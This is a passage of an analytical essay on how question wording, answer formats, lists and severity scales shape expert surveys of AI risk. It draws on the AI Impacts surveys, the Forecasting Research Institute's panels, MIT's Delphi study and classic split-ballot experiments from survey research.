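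| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and don't claim to know its cause. If respondents understood the two questions as describing the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but some may have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

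That preparation may explain much of the difference. A researcher who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind when she predicts the date by which all jobs will be automated, while a researcher who reads "every task" may picture ordinary tasks. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because several things changed at once in the comparison.

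The comparison between two answer formats is cleaner. Half the respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task by then. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until each would be reached. The 50% point came after 34 years in the first group's answers and after 17 years in the second group's. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

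A list of years may anchor forecasts. Someone who reads "50 years" may take it as a normal time frame, whereas someone who supplies the years herself starts from her own sense of the pace of progress. Whatever the cause, the format changed the forecast by 17 years. By comparison, the combined forecast moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period of about a year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

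The forecasts still moved closer between surveys. The organisers used both formats in both years, and even the more distant of the two 2023 forecasts was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Comparisons over time can be valid despite a format effect if the format stays the same, but a single date quoted from such a survey combines two forecasts.

### Extinction questions that gave similar answers

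The wording mattered much less on the most contested subject in the survey. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. One version asked about future AI advances in general, and another about people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% or 10% for each version, and 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version.

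Even here there is a trace of the pattern that Redelmeier and colleagues found. Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of AI-caused extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet 51% of those who read the version about control gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those who read the general version. The gap is small enough to be chance, according to a rough calculation from the group sizes, which is not in the paper.

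Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. These answers were slightly lower than those to the direct questions, though they should have been at least as high because the category is at least as broad as extinction.

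Partition dependence predicts that direction, because an equal share is 20% with five outcomes and 50% with a yes-or-no question. But the pull toward equal shares must have been weak. Under the formula, an option on a list of five gets at least w/5, where w is the weight on the equal share, so a respondent who gave the worst outcome 5% had a w of at most 0.25. For a respondent who answered 5% to a direct question, the limit is 0.1. The paper does not include this calculation, which assumes the formula is exact.

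Grace and colleagues also tested whether adding an example would change respondents' answers. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave four examples of such research. In 2023, half the respondents also saw a fifth example, about biases in AI. The extra example made no difference to the results, and 70% of respondents wanted the research to have higher priority.

These tests partly answer the criticism in Scientific American, where researchers objected that a question about extinction promoted the idea. The critics wanted more attention for harms such as discrimination, and mentioning bias as an example left the answers unchanged. Respondents were also free to dismiss extinction, and 42% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. But every version of the question mentioned extinction, so if reading the word raises people's estimates, comparing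 the groups can't detect it. The critics also worried that newspapers would repeat the number, which no change of wording could test.

### Percentages and odds

People also answered all these extinction questions in percentages. A public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found how much this can matter. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of the chances of other events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

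The versions differed in both their unit and their examples. People who see a percentage scale may think of whole numbers from 1 to 99 and write 1 or 5 to mean "very unlikely", while people who see odds are more likely to think of lotteries. The examples in the odds version also encouraged lower estimates, because rare accidents make very small numbers seem normal. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) proposed a test that would swap the examples. People answering in percentages would see mostly rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and those answering in odds would see common ones, such as throwing a five with a fair die.

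The announcement was about a different group. Between June and October 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. It is unclear whether these estimates would also have fallen sharply if the participants had answered in odds.

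An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the experts and superforecasters would have moved less than the public did, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The employee admitted that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that the size of the effect surprised them.

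A critic replied that experts could be less affected than the public and still be affected a great deal, because the effect on the public is nearly a millionfold. If odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both groups would still have moved far less than the public. Applying these hypothetical reductions to the medians above would put the superforecasters at about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts at about 1 in 330,000. A government would treat a risk of that size very differently from one of 3%.

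The employee's argument fits the tournament's experts better than it fits AI researchers in general. About 42% of those experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who have argued about a probability for years already have an estimate in mind. A conference author who has never tried to estimate the probability of extinction is more like a member of the public, at least on that question.

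The tournament also offers some evidence that the participants' views were settled. They discussed the risks for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. People who resist persuasion can still be influenced by the format of a question, though. The Tel Aviv physicians' answers differed between versions of the question, even though their opinions about heart attacks presumably didn't. A direct test would give AI experts the same examples and ask some for a probability in percentages and others for the same probability in odds.

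### The dispute over three scenarios for 2030

People also argued about the answer options in a later survey by the institute, whose AI panel, LEAP, includes technical and non-technical experts. One of the 18 questions in a report published in 2025 described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid), with no option for any other outcome.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a three-minute song that listeners judge as good as a record label's, and plan and book a week's family holiday. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. A critic on an online forum argued that this was already fast, so anyone who expected much less progress had no suitable answer. By calling the scenario slow, the designers also implied that a reasonable forecast would be faster.

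The two complaints involve different influences. The missing option is an omission, like the ignition left off the car diagram, and it forced people who expected little progress to choose an answer that didn't match their view. The "moderate" label works more like an anchor, because a respondent with no firm view could take it as the sensible middle, wherever the designers had put it. Another commenter suggested making AI as it stood in 2025 the bottom of the scale and asking separately how capable people thought it already was.

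One of the report's authors defended the question. The form asked which scenario matched best, so "slow" included anything slower and "rapid" anything faster, and the author trusted the panel to understand that. The form also acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree with the labels. The team had tried adding a section on current abilities, but longer questions tire people and make their answers worse. Other survey questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panellists had made the opposite objection, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

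That last point weakens the claim that the scale was plainly too fast, but it strengthens the doubts about the labels. If some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened and others thought it was far off, the same answer could represent very different forecasts. Nobody ran a version with a fourth option, so there was no estimate from this argument of how much the three scenarios changed anyone's answer.

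A separate error concerned what the percentages meant. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In fact, the form had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The two can differ a lot. Take an invented expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average share she should predict is:

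0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

Her correct answer to the institute's question is 34%, which a reader of the original report would have taken as her probability of rapid progress. Another expert could also answer 34% because she was certain that the panel would split that way whatever happened.

The institute asked indirectly because in 2030 it can count the panel's choices and score the predictions, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "was" rapid. One of its researchers added that asking about the group reduces the influence of a stubborn respondent who would say "rapid" regardless. These are fair points, but they assume that people answer the question as written. At least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, later admitted misreading it, and the institute dropped another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people had misunderstood it.

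By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its public summary. According to the corrected sentence, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction fixed the description of the answers, but it couldn't recover what each respondent had meant. The critic who explained the error suggested asking people directly for their own probability and asking about the panel in a separate question.

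The author who defended the scenarios also said in November 2025 that the panel's surveys included experiments on framing and form design, and that the institute would publish the results. For the scenario question, the useful experiment would give some panellists a fourth option, in which AI in 2030 can do little more than it could in 2025, and measure how much of that option's share came from each of the other three.

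## Does the list change the order of AI risks or only their scores?

Changes of format have moved experts' forecasts by decades and the public's estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. A government with money for three programmes could tolerate such shifts in scores if the same three risks always ranked highest. Other users also need accurate scores. MIT's Sloan business school says the team behind the MIT survey will next check whether companies' responses to AI risks are proportionate to the experts' concern.

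When experts pick a few risks from a list, the list can easily change the order, because splitting a popular risk into several items divides its supporters. Having experts score each risk separately avoids this problem. A scale that pulls every score towards the same value narrows the gaps between risks, but it changes their order only if it affects some risks more than others.

Nobody appears to have given matched groups of AI experts two versions of a risk list and compared the rankings. The MIT Delphi study comes closest because its panel judged the same 24 risks in two ways. Its published percentages also show roughly how a different grouping would have affected the ranking.

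### Five scores within a twentieth of a point

Saeri and colleagues recruited their 272 experts from 37 countries and published the results in June 2026. They invited 826 people and traced 163 of the experts to those invitations. The other 109 presumably came through a public sign-up form or the researchers' networks. The researchers warn that people who volunteer may worry about AI more than most experts do.

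MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, asked experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm for each risk in their own fields. These five risks had the highest mean severity, assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are:

| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
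| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The mean severities are almost identical. If four of the 71 experts on false information had put all their points one level higher, that risk would have matched the highest-rated ones.

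The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of experts. They don't show the effect of a different scale or list, because every expert used the same ones. Based on a rough calculation from the intervals, which is not in the paper, experts probably do give false information a lower chance of catastrophe than dangerous capabilities, but any of the differences among the other four could be due to which experts happened to take part.

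The order also depends on how the analyst summarises the answers. MIT's *Severity Rankings* page sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe by default, but readers can switch to mean severity. False information ranks fifth by mean severity but seventh or lower by chance of catastrophe. The other four risks in the table have a higher chance, and so do AI pursuing its own goals and governance failure, for which the paper's figures imply about 17% and 14%.

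False information has a high mean score because the experts expected it to do a lot of harm short of catastrophe. The points other than those for "catastrophic" average 3.21 for false information and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities, by a calculation that is not in the paper. Officials who plan for disasters could reasonably rank the risks differently from those who plan for ordinary years, even using the same answers.

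The order changed again when the experts imagined governments and companies making cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%, below environmental harm at 12% and inequality and unemployment at 11%, neither of which was among the top five by severity. A serious risk can be easy to reduce, so the two orders can differ without either being wrong. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the efforts in one short sentence, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Also, only 34 experts rated environmental harm.

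### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

Overreliance, meaning trusting AI too much or becoming dependent on it, ranked 8th when the experts picked their top concerns and 20th by severity. Both rankings used the same list, so the difference must come from the question or the people who answered it.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may pick risks that are prominent outside their own field. Anyone could pick overreliance, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Those who picked it without rating it may have been thinking of stories about lawyers who cited invented cases. But 111 is one of the larger groups of raters, so many of the people who picked overreliance probably rated it too.

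They also suggest that experts weigh concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture. This seems more likely. The scale covers ten kinds of harm:

- physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss and environmental damage
- toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to human rights, democracy and privacy

Nothing on the scale obviously fits loneliness or a gradual loss of the ability to think for oneself. One panellist picked overreliance because it "evolves silently" and would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on it. That expert could express the worry by picking the risk, but would have struggled to place it on the scale.

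Alternatively, experts may have counted likelihood as part of "concern". Overreliance is almost certain to do some harm by 2030, and an expert could pick it for that reason while doubting that it would kill a million people. The gap of 12 places may also reflect only a small difference in scores. If the scores in the middle of the ranking are as close together as those at the top, a few hundredths of a point could separate 12th from 20th.

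The study's public data could be used to check whether the difference between the experts and the other raters explains the gap. It can't if the 111 experts picked overreliance about as often as everyone else did.

The two methods also give different results for information risks, though the difference is smaller. Both place an information risk in the top five. By severity, the leading information risk is false information that AI systems spread by accident, while the leading ones among top concerns are deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared reality.

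### Merging and splitting the top concerns

Of the three concerns each expert gave, the most common were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised AI misinformation leaves people without shared facts. Nearly three quarters of the experts did not name even the most common concern.

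Some of the 272 panelists probably skipped this question, because no whole number of people out of 272 comes to 21.6%, while 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people out of 213 match the five percentages. This inference and the calculations that follow are not in the paper. With 213 answers, the share for weapons and cyberattacks could easily be six points higher or lower in another sample, so its lead over the other four is uncertain even with the same list. All five shares are well above the 12.5% that random picks would give.

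If the designers had combined disinformation and loss of consensus reality into one item, its share would have been between 22.1%, if everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation, and 43.7%, if nobody chose both. The same method can be used for weapons and dangerous capabilities.

| Merged line | Lowest possible share | Share if the two choices were unrelated | Highest possible share |
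|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation + loss of consensus reality | 22.1% | 38.9% | 43.7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks + dangerous capabilities | 26.8% | 42.6% | 48.4% |

If disinformation and loss of consensus reality were merged into one option, it would rank above weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) unless about 36 of the 46 people who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. That much overlap seems unlikely when people could pick only three of 24 options. The true threshold is somewhat lower than 36, though, because merging would free a pick for everyone who had chosen both, and some would use it on weapons and cyberattacks.

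Whoever decides which lines to merge could probably decide which risk comes first. Weapons and cyberattacks rank highest on the current list. Merging only the information lines would probably put information first. Merging only weapons with dangerous capabilities would certainly keep weapons first, and merging both pairs would leave the two merged risks close together at the top.

Splitting a category can also change which risk ranks first. The MIT list puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons in one category, which 57 people chose. If the list had separated them, as other lists do, and each of those people had picked one of the two, power centralisation would have come first unless at least 50 of them had picked the same one.

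How much sense these mergers make depends on how the categories are defined. Saeri and colleagues put harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could come from misuse, from AI acting against human goals, or from an accident. Misuse therefore fits both categories, although the list's designers wanted them to be distinct. But an expert who fears accidents has a good reason to want the two kept separate.

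The information merger is imprecise too, because the disinformation item also covers surveillance and censorship, and some of the 22.1% may have been thinking of those. The definition of power centralisation mentions growing inequality, which is also a separate item. Merging those two would raise the share for economic harms in the same way.

### The pull of a five-level scale

The two highest chances of catastrophe, 21.5% and 21.0%, are close to the 20% that an equal split of probability over five levels would give, and their intervals include 20%. A reader could therefore suspect that the scale produced them.

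The experts distinguished between risks and between scenarios rather than splitting their points equally. An equal split would give every risk a mean severity of 3 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. But the top risks have means near 3.5, six of the 24 risks have a chance of catastrophe below 10%, and the chance for competitive dynamics fell to 7% when the experts imagined efforts to reduce the risks.

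An equal split could still explain part of the scores. Under the formula for partition dependence, the 7% for competitive dynamics means that w, the weight on the equal split, was at most 0.35 for that question. This table, which is not in the paper, shows the beliefs that the published scores would imply if w were 0.35 for every risk.

| Published chance of catastrophe | Implied belief if w = 0.35 |
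|---|---|
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | 22.3% |
| 18.0% (power centralisation) | 16.9% |
| 16.6% (competitive dynamics) | 14.8% |
| 12.8% (false information) | 8.9% |
| 10% (the survey's reference level) | 4.6% |

The order is the same in both columns. The leading scores barely change because they were already near 20%, while the lower ones drop a lot. False information falls below 10%, and so would some of the other risks in the headline count of 18. According to MIT AI Risk Repository, most risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The finding that all 24 risks stay above 5% even with mitigations is even weaker, because if w were 0.25, every risk would score at least 5% even if all the experts thought a catastrophe impossible.

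The order of the risks is guaranteed to stay the same only if w is the same for every risk, and the experiments on knowledge suggest that it isn't. Suppose experts know one risk well, give it an 8% chance of catastrophe and have a w of 0.1. They know little about a second risk, give it 5% and have a w of 0.4. The survey results would be 9.2% for the well-known risk and 11% for the unfamiliar one, which reverses the order. The same effect could have favoured speculative risks over familiar ones in the MIT results.

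The MIT study can't show whether the number of levels affected the scores, because every expert used the same five. A published 21.5% could reflect either a firm belief of 21.5% or complete ignorance. To estimate w, researchers would have to give randomly chosen experts a scale with a different number of levels, for instance by splitting "catastrophic" in two, and see how the total for catastrophe changed.

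The 20% benchmark is uncertain because some experts ruled out the lowest levels of harm. One gave no points to "minor" harm because a teenager had already died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and a single death counts as "substantial". An expert who considers only three levels possible and splits the points equally would put 33% on catastrophe.

### Dollars, deaths and AI welfare

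A severity scale can change the order of the risks if its thresholds are stricter for some kinds of harm than for others. On the MIT scale, a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are equally catastrophic. This implies a value of $100,000 per life (a calculation not in the paper), while American regulators use more than $10 million. A risk that mainly costs money therefore reaches "catastrophic" much more easily than one that mainly kills. Saeri and colleagues concede a similar problem with the political examples, since permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

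The team had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. The change meant that fraud and cyberattacks had to cause larger losses to count as catastrophic, while the threshold for deaths stayed the same, so it could have moved some risks down the order. It also left a gap in the scale, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

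The same expert called the question "severely flawed". If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, the $100 billion total would count as a catastrophe even if most people were better off. Another expert argued that fraud with AI already costs more than $20 billion a year. That adds up to $100 billion over five years, so on this reading a catastrophe from fraud is almost certain. Fraud did not make the top five, so other experts must have doubted the figure or looked for a single large event.

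A third expert asked whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, who then miss transplants. If doctors replaced it with a blood test that the same patients could not afford, some of the harm would remain. Counting all harm will raise experts' scores for old problems such as fraud, pollution and inequality but hardly change their scores for new risks.

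AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer or deserve rights, fits the scale worst. All ten kinds of harm on the scale concern people, their property or the environment. The instructions were to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many experts found difficult. Experts also disagreed about what they were rating. One was more than 99.999% sure there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the harm might far exceed that of factory farming. Another thought current systems almost certainly can't suffer, and rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing they can.

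An average of those answers doesn't measure any one risk. Saeri and colleagues leave AI welfare out of their main charts and warn readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. Their headline finding, that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, still includes it. The top-three question had no columns to interfere with experts' answers, and one expert listed neglect of AI welfare alongside cyberweapons and biological threats.

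### The gap with forecasting tournaments

Saeri and colleagues compare the results of their MIT study with forecasting tournaments, whose participants gave AI catastrophes a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030. The lowest estimate for the MIT study's five most severe risks, 12.8%, is about 37 times the top of that range. But the MIT study counts much smaller disasters. Its threshold for a catastrophe was one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm, and the tournaments' threshold was 800 million deaths.

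Saeri and colleagues say their figures are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. One question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion, a threshold far lower for deaths and higher for money than the panel's. These comparisons can't show how much the panel overestimated, though the researchers accept that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

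The 2022 tournament on extinction shows how much the choice of people matters when the question stays the same. Besides the AI experts and superforecasters, two other groups took part, and Grace and colleagues report all four medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
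| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

The highest median is more than 12 times the lowest. In the MIT study, a different group of experts rated the severity of each risk, and the researchers suspect that specialists worry more about their own subjects. If every group exaggerated to the same degree, the order would stay the same. But if the 68 experts on competitive dynamics are naturally more prone to alarm than the 163 on lack of transparency, part of the gap between those risks' scores reflects who rated them.

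### Eleven scenarios instead of 24 risks

Grace and colleagues used a different list in their 2023 survey. They asked 1,345 of the researchers who responded whether each of 11 scenarios deserved no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
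| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two information risks lead the AI Impacts list, while weapons lead the MIT picks. The merging calculation suggests that one reason may be the survey format. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey could rate both information scenarios as extreme without lowering their ratings of other risks, but MIT's experts had only three picks to divide among 24 risks. If the MIT information risks had been combined into one item, it would probably have come first, and the two surveys would have agreed on the top risk.

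The two results could also differ for other reasons. Someone can think deepfakes deserve substantial concern without putting them in a top three, so the AI Impacts question measures how many people share a concern, while the MIT question measures how many put it ahead of other risks. Some MIT respondents probably chose the combined category because it includes cyberattacks, which the virus scenario doesn't mention. The AI Impacts respondents were published AI researchers rather than specialists in AI risks, and they answered two years earlier about a much longer period.

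Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so they could have ranked first on likelihood alone.

Counting only "extreme" concern changes the order slightly. False information and manipulation still come first and second, but dangerous groups drop from joint third to fifth, behind authoritarian rulers and inequality. Survey respondents could add their own scenario, but only 115 did.

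### The placings that hold up

Neither paper includes this comparison, and the surveys' categories match only loosely. For example, AI Impacts' scenarios on authoritarian rulers and inequality both overlap with power centralisation.

| Risk | MIT top concerns | MIT mean severity | MIT chance of catastrophe | The same, with mitigations | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1st | Joint 1st | 21.0% | 12% | Joint 3rd |
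| Power centralisation | 2nd | 4th | 18.0% | 11% | Joint 3rd and 5th |
| Information risks | 3rd and joint 4th | 5th | 12.8% (false information) | Below 10% | 1st and 2nd |
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 4th | Joint 1st | 21.5% | 12% | No scenario |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside top five | Outside top five | About 17% | 9% | Outside top five |

Weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top in every column, so their placing is the most reliable, but only as a combined category. The placing of power centralisation is almost as reliable and doesn't depend on combining two very different threats.

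Information risks come near the top whenever experts say what concerns them. Since the 2024 report, respondents to the World Economic Forum's surveys, which use another list, have ranked misinformation first or second among risks for the next two years. Information risks rank lower when experts are asked about catastrophe, probably because they expect false information to cause a great deal of damage but not a million deaths.

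Which risk ranks first depends on whether the ranking uses picks or severity scores, and probably on whether two lines are merged. The top severity scores are also too close to tell which risk is highest.

Where the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals ranks depends heavily on the method. This risk misses the top five by concern and by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is about the same as that of competitive dynamics, which ties for first by mean severity. Fear of AI escaping human control would probably have ranked higher if the MIT researchers had not split this risk from dangerous capabilities when they revised their taxonomy.

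## Does asking without a list work better?

An organiser who cannot decide whether cyberattacks and biological weapons belong together could give the experts no list and let them decide. An open question such as "Which AI risks concern you most over the next five years?" lets each expert choose which risks to include, what to call them and how specific to be. Survey researchers have compared open and closed questions since the 1970s, often in split-ballot experiments.

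### The same question with and without options

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran one of the best-known comparisons of open and closed questions in the 1970s, asking people what they want from work. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* gives the wording of both versions. In the closed version, people chose what they would most prefer in a job from a card that listed high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The open version said that people look for different things in a job and asked what the person would most prefer. Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five options.

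In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested how far a bad list could mislead. They asked one group to name the most important problem facing the country. The other group could choose the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution, or name a different problem if they preferred. Only about 2% of the open group named any of the four, but 60% of the closed group chose one of them. Each group had fewer than 200 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

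Other comparisons show the same pattern. Schuman and Presser asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. In a 1986 survey, people named the most important event or change of the past 50 years, according to a review of one of Schuman's books on the political science site Good Authority. Pew Research Center's *Increase in Early Voting* has more detail on the comparison from the 2008 American election.

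| Question | Answer | Share when listed | Share when volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What children most need to learn | To think for themselves | 61.5% | 4.6% |
| Most important national problem | Quality of public schools | 32% | 1% |
| Most important event or change in 50 years | Invention of the computer | 30% | 1% |
| Issue that mattered most to the voter | The economy | 58% | 35% |
| Issue that mattered most to the voter | Energy policy | 6% | Under 0.5% |

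All these questions asked for a single answer, so the effect should be weaker when people rate each item separately.

Open questions don't always get better answers. Schuman and Scott's closed question about problems was clearly misleading, because they had chosen four problems that people rarely mention. But for the computer, the open question's 1% seems less plausible than the closed question's figure. People asked about "events" may have thought only of wars and assassinations, and listing the computer would have shown them that inventions counted. Similarly, an expert asked to name AI risks could think only of what AI systems do and forget the electricity they use.

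Schuman and Scott concluded that questions with and without a list can both mislead. Mystery Pollster (2006), a blog about opinion polls, quotes their advice to study changes over time and differences between groups rather than treat the answers as an absolute ranking of preferences. Data from the 2008 election only partly support this advice. When voters chose from a list, 68% of Obama's supporters and 46% of McCain's picked the economy, a gap of 22 points. When they answered in their own words, 50% of Obama's supporters and 18% of McCain's named it, a gap of 32 points. Obama's supporters chose the economy more often in both formats, but the size of the gap depended on the format.

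The economy came first in both formats. *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?* (Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel, 2020) describes a 2003 experiment in which open and closed questions about the problems facing the internet also produced similar rankings. A list that includes the leading answers seems to change the share of people who choose each answer more than the ranking, while a list that omits them can put a different answer first. The MIT list draws on 74 frameworks, so it probably includes most of the risks that experts would name first. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking a random half of a group of AI experts without a list.

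### Why few people use "other"

Most closed questions could avoid this problem if people wrote in answers missing from the list. In an experiment by Schuman and Scott, about 39% of the people given a list of four problems named one that was not on it, so Schuman's view that people hardly ever do this, even when the interviewer encourages it, is too strong. But about 93% of the people asked without a list named a problem other than those four, which suggests that more than half of the people with another problem in mind chose one from the list instead.

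There are several likely reasons. The options indicate what kind of answer the researcher wants, so a very different answer can seem out of place. Recognising a problem on a list is easier than remembering one that isn't there. Someone who uses "other" has to decide that the missing problem is worse than all the listed ones, then put it into words. As in the experiments with fault trees, people may not notice what is missing.

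Extra effort alone is enough to make many people skip a question. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* compares 92 open questions from 2018 to 2021. The one skipped most often, by 52% of people, was in effect an "anything else?" question, asking whether any other measures would do a lot to reduce inequality between Black and white Americans.

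When people's preferred answer isn't listed, they often choose a similar one that is. In 2009 a police officer, James Crowley, arrested the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates, and two polls asked Americans who was to blame. One offered "both" as an option, and 29% chose it. The other did not, and 10% gave that answer anyway. The share who blamed Crowley was 11% in the first poll and 25% in the second. The polls were not a split-ballot experiment, so other differences between them may have contributed.

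Grace and colleagues let AI researchers add a scenario to a list of 11. Only 115 of the 1,345 researchers (8.6%) did so, close to the 8% of voters who went beyond the five issues in 2008. The researchers rated each scenario separately, so they could add one without giving up another. Of those who added a scenario, 75% considered it a substantial or extreme concern.

Comparing that 75% with the figures for the 11 scenarios, where it would rank third, is misleading because people usually add scenarios that worry them, and the other researchers never rated these additions. The 75% amounts to about 86 people, or 6% of everyone who saw the question. The low number of additions could mean that the 11 scenarios covered nearly everything, or that the researchers stopped thinking of others once they had rated them. Schuman and Presser's question about work shows why the organisers can't tell which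 from the number alone.

### News, effort and fluency

Open questions have biases too. From January 2005, the war in Iraq was the most common answer in almost every CBS News poll that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, according to Frankovic, the network's director of surveys. In one poll 31% named the war, and no other issue had reached 10% for months. Those answers may have accurately reflected public concern, or just what was on television. An organiser who asked AI experts an open question in the week after a large theft by hackers would have the same doubt about their answers.

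*Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* describes an experiment that tested whether answers to open-ended questions reflect what matters to people or only what comes to mind. It found that, on balance, the answers reflect people's important concerns.

However, the wording of an open question can matter as much as the options in a closed one. During the recession of 2009, American researchers asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. About half the answers concerned the economy or jobs, and about 1% concerned the environment. When the researchers asked for the most serious problem the world would face in the future if nobody did anything to stop it, about a quarter of the answers concerned the environment and about a tenth concerned the economy. Open questions about AI risks "today" and "by 2100" would probably produce different lists too.

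People also skip open questions more often than closed ones, at an average rate of about 18% compared with 1% to 2% in Pew Research Center's online surveys. The median skip rate for demanding open questions was three times that for easy ones. Only 3% of Democrats skipped a question about their preferred candidate for president, presumably because most already had an answer. Experts who have never thought about which AI risk is worst have no such answer ready, so they may be more likely to skip the question.

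Critics also suspect that open questions measure how well people express themselves. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* gives them some support. Americans with a postgraduate degree wrote an average of 107 characters, compared with 74 for those with a high school diploma or less, and people with less education skipped more questions. But Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that nearly everyone answered the open questions in American election surveys, and that those who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer. AI experts are highly educated, so this problem should be smaller for them, though some members of the MIT panel, who came from 37 countries, may have found it hard to write in English.

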